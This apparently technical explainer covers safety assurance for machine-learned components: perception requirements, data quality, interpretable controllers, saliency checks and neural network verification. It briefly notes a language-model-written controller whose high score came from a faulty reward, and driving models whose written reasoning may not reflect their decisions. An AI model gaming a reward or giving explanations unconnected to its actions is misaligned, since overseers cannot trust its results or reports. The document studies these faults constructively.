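Paterson and colleagues go through the same steps for a car that must obey stop signs. They start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and allow for how many signs the car meets, how many frames show each sign and how far the car takes to stop. They conclude that the detector should correctly detect and locate stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It should falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.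 But they don't give the acceptable number of missed signs, so a reader can't check whether 95% is strict enough.

In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues combine all three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score rises when a detector finds more real objects, reports fewer false ones, and draws boxes that overlap better with the true ones. It is a poor safety requirement by itself, because a detector that misses more signs can still reach the threshold by drawing better boxes. They require a justification that the threshold satisfies the original three requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

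The requirement on the network can be looser if some of its misses do no harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which relates perception errors to a vehicle's mean time between failures, finds that only 19.9% of severe perception errors in its motorway example could become vehicle-level failures. The detector could therefore make about five severe errors for every vehicle-level failure the target allows. The truck's developers might claim a similar factor for people who step aside, but they would need data on how people in that warehouse behave.

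### The aircraft braking case

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a complete derivation with numbers for an aircraft emergency braking system, in which a camera and a neural network detect "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. Pai considers only the system's alert to the crew. The pilots are the main safeguard, so the safety assessment rates a malfunctioning alert as minor, which allows a malfunction probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

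A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into system failures, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Halving this to allow for an average of two signs per flight and a four-hour flight time gives the network and its confirmation logic a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The system must detect the sign within 12 images. This limit follows from a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots, a detection distance of at most 85 metres, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and braking at up to 6 m/s². At that speed the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 while it brakes, which leaves 19 metres, or roughly 1.2 seconds, for detection.

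The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, then

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ (12 choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

The sum reaches the target at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p ≤ 0.1, which a network that finds the sign in 90% of images would meet. At p = 0.1, the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target.

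The upper limit on p depends on how many detections the confirmation rule requires. It would be about 0.177 for 5 detections and about 0.087 for 7. A lower threshold also makes false alerts more likely, but the derivation leaves these out, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Pai also derives how many test images would show that the network meets its requirement. The formula is

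n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the tolerated error in the measured miss rate and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, the team needs 26,393 independent images.

Another requirement limits the share of misses in any set of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. Taken literally, this limit seems to be a mistake. Three misses exceed it, and a network with p = 0.1 and purely random misses would have three or more in about 11% of sets, although the system would still confirm nearly all of those signs.

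The derivation assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no other objects that look like the sign. It also departs from normal aviation practice, which assigns failure probabilities only to hardware. Pai defines one for the network as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. The network is deterministic, but those inputs arrive with some frequency, so its errors do too.

The most doubtful assumption is independence. Pai acknowledges that the 12 images come from one video and are not independent, but argues that the formula is only for setting the requirements, and that the team must verify the finished system with realistic, dependent images. This defence works only if the team directly tests how many signs the system misses, not just how many images. Suppose one sign in ten is so faded that the network misses it in every image, while it never misses the others. The network's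 miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but the system fails on 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

### Why successive frames fail together

The truck has the same problem. If the network misses a worker because a grey coat blends into grey shelving, it will probably miss the worker again a tenth of a second later, because the coat and the shelving will still be there. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes this correlation to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, which largely determine whether a detector finds the object.

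*Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) illustrates this effect with an attempt to reduce misses by tracking animals from frame to frame. Tracking helps mainly when the detector finds an animal once and then misses it in several later frames, but this seldom happened. The share of animals found rose only slightly, while false detections increased significantly.

Some misses do last a single frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with cases where the detector misses an object but finds it in the frames just before and after. Three frames would protect the truck against these misses. A real network probably has both kinds of miss, and the proportions matter a great deal. In each row of the table, the network misses people in 10% of frames.

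| Pattern of misses | Person missed in all 3 frames | Person missed in all 10 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% of people missed in every frame, other misses independent | 1 in 93 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% of people missed in every frame, no other misses | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

In the second row, the network misses one person in a hundred in every frame. This already makes it more than ten times worse than required, and extra frames barely help. The average accuracy over frames is the same in all three rows, so the developers cannot use it to tell which of these networks they have.

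Average accuracy also does not show how long the misses last. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that in fast-changing surroundings, losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error over the same time. They fed artificial perception errors to a self-driving program in a simulator, and varied the average length of the gaps in detection separately from the share of time the program could detect the vehicle ahead.

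Some researchers still assume that detection results are independent from frame to frame because it simplifies the mathematics. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) uses this assumption to calculate how many frames a detector needs to find a person. For a detector that finds people in 90% of frames, the average is 1.1 frames, but this figure doesn't account for people the detector misses in every frame.

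Defining the failure as a run of misses is safer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead, which the tracking program loses after 9 consecutive misses. Another 5 misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred in 10% of frames, a run of 14 would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, which is not credible. *The missing link* (2021) proposes that the safety case state explicitly how errors in single frames combine into hazardous sequences, and allows this link to differ between conditions.

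For the truck, the requirement could be that the network misses the person in all three frames in at most one in a thousand encounters. The team would count encounters rather than frames, and report the results separately for people who are kneeling, half hidden or in dark clothing.

### The operational design domain

These figures are meaningful only for a stated operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. For the truck, it might specify indoor aisles, a minimum light level, a dry floor and a top speed of 2 m/s. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) separates what the scene may contain from the technical form of the input, such as image size and resolution. The team needs to specify both, because a new camera can take the network outside its domain even if the warehouse stays the same.

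A failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs, so a list of conditions is not enough to determine it. Suppose the network misses one standing person in 10,000 but one kneeling person in 50. If 1% of the people in the truck's path are kneeling, it misses about 0.03% of people overall, which is below the limit of 0.1%. During a stock count, when 20% are kneeling, it misses about 0.4%. The truck then fails its requirement, even though the network is the same and all the conditions are still within the stated domain.

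Paterson and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how to show that such a description is complete. One practical approach is to list the features that could affect the network and the range of each. For the stop-sign detector, they use four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The robustness requirement is that the detector must reach its required score across all these ranges.

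### Data requirements

AMLAS sorts data requirements into relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to trace data requirements to the safety requirements they support.

Relevance is how well the data match the intended use. For the truck, this means images taken from the height and angle of its own camera. Hawkins illustrates the requirements with about 52,000 images of German roads for a vehicle that will drive in Britain. The team removed signs that Britain does not use, and justified the different camera because it had the same resolution and comparable performance. But Germany drives on the right, so the remaining signs still tend to appear on the opposite side of the image from where they would in Britain.

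Completeness is much harder to achieve. The levels listed for the stop-sign detector give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304, more than the total number of images. Some combinations are impossible, but the team would still need far more images to have several of each possible one. Hawkins reports that the dataset had too few images with heavy rain and fills the gap with artificial ones, some of them made with generative AI. The team must then also show that artificial rain affects the network as real rain does. If nearly all the truck's images of people lying on the floor came from a simulator, the network might learn to recognise the simulator's graphics instead of the people.

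Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. Its high average accuracy was therefore little evidence of how well it worked for women. Merging rare classes can make a dataset look balanced, as Hawkins and colleagues do with warning signs for different animals. That may be harmless for wildlife signs, but if the truck's developers merged "kneeling" with "standing", they would hide the weakness they most need to find.

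Label accuracy affects how many errors a model makes. In a study by Krause and colleagues, cited in the AMLAS guidance, retinal specialists labelled medical images. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the labels came from three specialists resolving their disagreements than when they came from a majority vote. Label errors in the test data can be worse, because they hide the network's errors. If the people labelling the truck's test images overlook one person in 200, and the network misses the same hard-to-see people, the test will count those misses as correct, so it could not demonstrate a miss rate as low as one in a thousand.

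Test data can also leak into training. If the team shuffles the frames of a video and sets aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test image will have an almost identical neighbour in the training data. The network can then score well by memorising particular people and places. The team should divide the data by recording, and preferably by warehouse. Developers can also cause leakage by trying dozens of models on the same test images and keeping the best. Under AMLAS, developers therefore don't see the verification data until they consider the model ready for release.

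Verification data have two purposes, finding faults and estimating the miss rate, which require different mixes of images. Paterson and colleagues want difficult but realistic cases over-represented, so that the team discovers where the network fails. Pai's sample-size formula requires images in the proportions that occur in service, since otherwise the measured miss rate does not apply there. It is best to use a separate set for each purpose.

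### Learning by trial and reward

Some learned components control movement, as a network that steers the truck would. They can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The team then has no labelled dataset to check. Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS to this case as AMLAS-RL.

The scoping stage stays the same. In stage 2, the requirements describe sequences of behaviour, because a single action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. These requirements also overlap with the system requirements. In stage 3, the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan in place of the three datasets. The four data properties now apply largely to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics accurately and cover the operating environment. In stage 4, the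 reward function goes into the development log, because a program can maximise its reward in unintended ways. In stage 6, the error log has to cover sequences of states.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps of any mission in unsafe zones. It passed the developers' 1,000 random trials, with 60.2% of missions successful, 7.56% ending in a collision and an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. It also passed the verification team's 500 random trials. In the team's next 250 trials, which started close to the obstacle, the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3.

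With only 250 trials, the fall in the success rate could be chance. The time in unsafe zones is stronger evidence, and it also reveals a flaw in the earlier tests. The requirement limits every mission to 20 steps, but the developers compared that limit with an average. Even with an average of 15.9, many missions could have been well over the limit, and the published results do not show how many were.

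## Choosing a model that people can inspect

When a safety team selects a model in the fourth stage of AMLAS, it may want the model to be interpretable as well as accurate. An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read and check, such as a short list of rules. The alternative is to use an opaque model, such as a neural network, and have a separate method explain its output afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation.

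### The case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for interpretable models whenever an error could seriously harm someone. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

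An explanation can also predict the outputs correctly and still give the wrong reason. Suppose everybody in the truck's test images wears a high-visibility vest. The explanation "the truck brakes for vests" would fit every image, even if the network responds to the shape of people's legs. An assessor who believed it would worry about visitors without vests and overlook the danger to people kneeling, whose legs form a different shape.

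Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which helped them find errors in the data.

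Both examples use data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or the age of a cable. A camera image has only pixels, and a short rule about a few of them would be useless. Rudin concedes that there is no clear definition of interpretability for images. She proposes a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training images, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones from which researchers derived them. The comparisons are part of the model's computation, but layers of opaque calculation still determine what counts as similar. Someone reviewing the truck could see that a shape matched a prototype of a kneeling worker, but could not tell which other kneeling workers would match.

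Rudin suggests a rule that companies should not deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require them to report how well interpretable models performed. This would suit a safety case, since it would show the assessor how much performance the developers gained by choosing an opaque model.

### Readable models under TR 5469

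Interpretable models also have a practical advantage under the standards. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, engineers can extract what a learning algorithm has found, validate it and add it to general engineering knowledge. They can then treat a model that applies this knowledge as class I, which the existing standards cover, or rewrite the knowledge as ordinary software. For example, a trained model might reveal a simple relationship between the truck's load and its braking distance. Engineers could confirm the relationship on a test track and program it as a formula, so the trained model would never need to run on the truck.

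People can inspect a model only if they can understand what it has learned. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. TR 5469 warns that trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand, despite their reputation for being easy to read, and mentions methods for finding smaller ones. It also acknowledges that more explainable models sometimes make worse decisions.

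### Turning a neural controller into a decision tree

It is hard to train a good decision tree directly by trial and reward. Researchers therefore often train a neural network first and then train a tree to imitate it, which they call distillation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an influential method called VIPER. It works as follows:

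1. Train a neural network to control the system.
2. Let the network control a simulation, and record each state and the action it chose.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the action from the state, giving more weight to states where a wrong action is costly.
4. Let the tree control the simulation, and record which action the network would have chosen in each state the tree reaches.
5. Add these records to the earlier ones and train a new tree.
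6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, and keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 matters because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't. If the network always keeps the truck in the middle of the aisle, records of its driving contain no examples of how to recover from drifting towards a rack. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) confirmed on simple control tasks and simulated robots that imitation works better when the training data include states the imitating model reaches.

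The weight in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after action a in state s, and V(s) is the total if the network chooses the action. In an empty aisle, the network's choice might be worth 10 and the worst action 9.5, so the weight is 0.5. Close to a person, the worst action might be worth only 2, and the weight is 8. The training program then samples the second state 16 times as often, and the tree uses its limited number of questions where they matter most.

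For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree that got a perfect score with 769 nodes (counting both questions and final actions). Without the weights, a perfect score took 7,967 nodes. Three nodes were enough to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Bastani and colleagues also found a fault in a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but an automated checker found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They fixed the fault by adding one question at the top of the tree, and the checker then confirmed that the tree could never lose. Such a local repair would be much harder in a neural network. However, the original network did not have this fault, so distillation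 had introduced it. A team that distills a network into a tree therefore has to verify the tree itself and cannot rely on tests of the network.

The larger trees are readable only in principle. In a tree where every question has two answers, about half the nodes are final actions. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each final action and the questions leading to it, the 31-node tree takes less than three hours, the 769-node tree about 64 hours, and the 9,757-node tree about 20 working weeks. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the similar point that a computer can always list the rules behind an action in a deep tree, but people cannot work through the tree themselves.

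### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent trees are often much smaller. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) distilled networks into trees, then trained the trees further by trial and reward. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distilled a network that switches connections in a simulated power grid to prevent overloads. In the table, higher scores are better, and parameters are the numbers that define a model.

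| Simulated task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 195 points, 44 parameters | 185 points, 497 parameters |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 points, 20 parameters | 1,000 points, 369 parameters |
| Landing a spacecraft | 298 points, 50 parameters | 294 points, 450 parameters |
| Landing it in wind, with noisy controls | 259 points, about 171 parameters | 272 points, 450 parameters |
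| Running a grid for three weeks | 59 of 100 runs completed, 199 nodes | 37 of 100 runs completed |

The first four rows are from Hirota and colleagues and are averages of only three training runs, so the small differences mean little. The further training made a large difference on the hardest task, where a tree that only imitated a network scored 125.

Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network the tree outperformed in the grid results was only partly trained. The network also sampled its actions from a probability distribution, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. In one run the tree briefly loaded a power line to more than 1.2 times its limit, so it was not safer in every respect. Dmitruka and Freivalds regard it as a candidate for an interpretable controller, not a safety-certified system.

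This experiment also illustrates Rudin's warning about explanations. The tree matched the network's first choice of action in 78.3% of test states, but the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how they were connected. The tree would therefore be a poor explanation of the network. If the tree itself runs the grid, this doesn't matter, because its questions are the real reasons for its actions. A developer who shows the assessor a readable tree should install that tree rather than the network it came from.

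Other researchers write controllers as short programs. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote Python controllers for video games and revised them based on the results. The first Pong controllers lost because they moved the paddle to where the ball was. One revision changed the target to where the ball would be five time steps later and made the paddle position more precise, which raised the score from −8 to +18. A programmer can read this change and see why it helps. In three of six games, the programs beat a neural network trained for 20 million steps, and they lost to it in the other three.

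Many revisions made the programs worse, so the researchers had to keep the best version from each run. Some high scores were misleading. A program for a simulated humanoid robot scored 473, mostly for staying upright, but typically ended up 44 centimetres behind its starting point. The fault is in the reward. Readable code does not prevent this kind of fault, although it may make it easier to notice.

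Programs and trees also perform well in a few other simulations. The control programs in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) are all under 35 lines long. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports trees of up to 31 questions that come close to a neural network's reward over a 14-day test. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained logic circuits that were competitive with neural networks on five simulated robots. A reviewer can see which inputs affect each of the circuits' decisions.

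There are exceptions. In the broadest comparison, Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler controllers and found that no type of model was best on every task. A small neural network offered the best balance of readability and performance for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. None of the simple models, including small neural networks, reached the target score in Seaquest, a game described by 180 variables. Kohler and colleagues measured readability by a program's size and the time it takes to compute one action, and did not ask people to read the programs.

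Trees can also make control less smooth. A plain tree has a fixed set of actions, so it may alternate between pushing left and pushing right where a network would apply a small, steady force. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures this effect in a tree that balances a pole. In the truck, this switching could wear out the brakes or shift the load. One way to avoid the switching is to put a simple formula at the end of each branch, as Hirota and colleagues do.

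For the truck, the greatest limitation of these controllers is that their inputs must be numbers that already have a meaning, such as the position of a ball or the load on a line. In games, other software first turns the image into a list of objects. If a neural network does this, perception remains opaque even though people can read the controller.

### A speed rule for the warehouse truck

Suppose the truck's developers train a network to choose the speed and then distil it into five rules. The truck applies the first rule whose condition is true.

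| Rule | Condition | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera check has failed | 0 |
| 2 | A person in the path is less than 1 m away | 0 |
| 3 | A person in the path is less than 4 m away | 1 m/s |
| 4 | The end of a rack is less than 5 m away | 1 m/s |
| 5 | None of the above | 2 m/s |

A reviewer can see that the rules give exactly one speed in every situation, and that nothing can override a failed camera check. A few tests are enough to cover each rule and both sides of each threshold.

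The reviewer can also compare the thresholds with the truck's braking distance. At 1 m/s, the truck travels 0.6 m during the 0.6 seconds that the network, computer and brakes take to respond, and another 0.5 m while braking. It needs 1.1 m to stop, so rule 2 acts 10 cm too late. If the team raises the threshold to 1.5 m, a truck that started slowing from 2 m/s when the person was 4 m away is still moving at about 1.2 m/s when it reaches the new threshold. It then needs at most 1.41 m to stop, just under the 1.5 m available.

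The table also has no rule that accounts for how the person is moving. The truck needs 1.6 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, and somebody walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers more than 2 m in that time, so the new threshold is safe only for people who stand still. A reviewer could find this omission in minutes, whereas in a network it might show up only if somebody thought to test for it.

Reading the speed rules will not show whether the truck detects people correctly. If the camera network misses somebody, rule 5 makes the truck drive at full speed. The developers can argue that the speed rules are class I, but they have to justify the network separately.

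### Heat maps and the tests they failed

For networks that interpret images, the most common post-hoc explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the score. The simplest method calculates

aᵢ = |∂p/∂xᵢ|,

where p is the network's score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A pixel appears bright if a small change in it would change the score a lot. This is the same kind of calculation that the training program performs for the weights. Other methods modify it to produce cleaner pictures, or cover random parts of the image and record how the score changes.

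A heat map should at least depend on what the network has learned, so it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layers nearest the output. The maps from the simple method and from another method, GradCAM, changed. But the maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, did not change even when all the weights were random. An assessor could therefore see a convincing outline of a person in such a map whether or not the network could recognise people.

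The researchers also trained networks on randomly assigned labels, so there was nothing meaningful to learn. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both checks. The others produced similar-looking maps for trained and untrained networks.

Later work made this result less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the checks with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the correct answer. This time Guided BackProp passed, as did the simple method. One plausible reason is that a map that merely traces edges looks right if the image contains only one object. The choice of images may therefore have partly caused the original failures. But the new result doesn't show that the maps are accurate. Nobody knows what the correct map would be, and a test that both methods pass gives no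 reason to prefer one of them.

Even an accurate map of where a network found its evidence leaves out most of what an assessor needs to know, because it does not show how the network used that evidence. Rudin shows an image of a husky for which the map of evidence for "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". TR 5469 similarly concludes that explanations of a network's middle layers cannot justify safety by themselves, because unexplained processing in the other layers can invalidate them.

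Heat maps are more useful as a source of ideas for tests. If a map of the truck's network highlights a worker's vest, the team can photograph the same worker in the same place without the vest. If the score drops sharply, the team has learned from the experiment, rather than from the map, that the network depends on vests.

### Written reasoning in driving models

Some driving models from 2025 and 2026 include a language model and produce both a planned path and a written account of the scene, such as "a pedestrian is about to cross, so slow down". The account is easier to understand than a heat map, but it raises the same question of whether it reflects what determined the action.

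The order in which a driving model works partly shows whether its written explanation influenced the path it planned. If the model plans the path first and writes the text afterwards, the text cannot have influenced the path. If it writes the text first, the text may have had an influence, but the part that plans the path usually receives the camera images too and could plan from those alone. Training on explanations written by people doesn't guarantee that the text influences the path, because a model can learn to write what a sensible driver would say without learning to act on it.

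Developers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects its decisions, much as Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps. They can replace "the path is clear" with "a person is kneeling ahead", without changing the images, and check whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the text had little to do with the decision. They can also remove a pedestrian from the images and check whether the text and the path both change. Even if a model passes both tests, its text may omit other influences, such as a tendency to slow down on wet roads. A supplier who offers written reasoning as safety evidence should provide the results of such tests for the situations that matter most.

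### What explanations are useful for

Explanations have helped developers find spurious cues, which are features that happen to coincide with the right answer in the training data. Rudin describes a network for diagnosing disease from X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, not anything about the patient's body. Even a roughly accurate heat map can reveal this kind of mistake, because developers can then check whether the network relies on the cue.

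TR 5469 notes that explanations can help investigators after an accident if the system recorded its input data and the investigators can reproduce the explanations. With the five speed rules, an investigator would need only the recorded inputs to establish which rule the truck applied. If the truck applied rule 5 while a person was in its path, the fault was in the perception. The investigator could then run the recorded images through the network again, but a heat map would give only hints about why the network missed the person.

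Explanations for operators must be quick to read and reliable. Hirota and colleagues trained some of their trees to show their next ten actions, so that a person could intervene before something went wrong. Unlike a written reason, this kind of explanation is easy to check by comparing the predicted actions with what the system does next. In 96 landings in wind, the forecasts predicted 15 of the 17 crashes, typically about seven time steps ahead. They also predicted a crash in 29 of the 79 successful landings, so about two in three warnings were false. Hirota and colleagues consider this caution desirable, but an operator who received so many false warnings might well start to ignore them.

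Some evidence suggests that people find small trees easier to understand. Kohler and colleagues cite several user studies in which trees were easier to understand than models made of equations, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another in which trees compared well with a neural network. But a reviewer can understand a model without finding its faults, and one who finds a tree easy to follow may become overconfident.

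Before relying on reviewers in a safety case, a company could measure how much a readable model helps them find faults. It could plant known faults in several versions of the truck's speed rules, such as a threshold that is too short or a missing condition, and ask two groups of assessors to find them without telling them which versions are faulty. One group would see only the test results, and the other would also see the rules. The company would then compare how many faults each group found. The same experiment would work for heat maps and written reasoning, with faulty networks in place of faulty rules.

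## Proving properties of a neural network

A person can check a five-rule speed table by reading it. For a neural network, a program called a verifier can sometimes do the checking. It tries to prove a statement of this form:

for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) satisfies the condition P.

Suppose a small network computes the truck's commanded speed from the distance to the nearest person, the truck's current speed and its load. X could contain every combination of these inputs in which the person is less than 1.5 m away, and P could require the commanded speed to be zero. A proof would show that P holds for every combination in X, whereas a million tests would check at most a million of them.

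A verifier either proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in X for which P is false), or runs out of time, which is not evidence for or against the statement.

### Bounds and splits

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show the main methods:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The task is to prove that y is never negative.

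The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest y is then 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2. The interval [−1, 2] includes negative numbers, so the proof fails. The bounds are correct but too loose, because y can't actually reach −1. That would require h₁ = 0, which needs x₁ = 0, and h₂ = 1, which needs x₁ = 1.

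Linear relaxation avoids some of this looseness by expressing each bound as a formula in the inputs. Here h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, because the sum is never negative. The graph of h₂ has a kink where x₁ = x₂, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0, which gives y ≥ −0.5. This bound is closer to the true minimum but still doesn't prove the property.

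Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Splitting at the kink removes the need for an approximation:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is never negative.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is never negative.

The two cases cover every input, so the property is true.

A verifier could also divide the square of possible inputs into small squares and apply interval bounds to each. With squares of side 0.01, this proves y ≥ −0.01. Smaller squares give a tighter bound, but no finite number of them proves y ≥ 0. This method works well for networks with a few inputs. A network that takes an image has thousands of inputs, and even halving the range of each would produce far too many pieces to check.

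Splitting at kinks can also become impractical. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero when its sum is negative, has one kink, so a network with 300 ReLUs could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, verifiers can skip most cases, because bounds often show that a unit's sum stays on one side of zero throughout the region, and each split tightens the bounds on other units.

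### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the distance and angles between two aircraft and their speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

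Engineers previously tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It splits on a unit only after repeated attempts to satisfy that unit's equation have failed. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest.

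| Property | Result | Total run time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
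| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out for the 1 network tested | Not given |

The 35 networks that failed the second property turned out to be acceptable. They were strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they could rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft was far away. The property was too strict, and a team can also make the opposite mistake of proving a property that is too weak to matter.

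The best verifiers now handle these networks easily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers solved all 186 combinations of property and network within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of the combinations. Splitting still matters, since a deliberately simple entry that used linear relaxation without branch and bound proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

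### What verifiers solved in 2026

In the main track of VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. That rate depends heavily on which problems researchers submitted, and nearly a third were small sentence-classification problems, so the results for individual problem sets are more informative.

| Problem set | Size of network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 100% |
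| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | 100% |
| Photographs, older large network (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 100% of 18 problems |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | 52 × 52 pixel images | 92% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Hard problems from networks trained for robustness | 7-layer networks | 63% |
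| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 62% |

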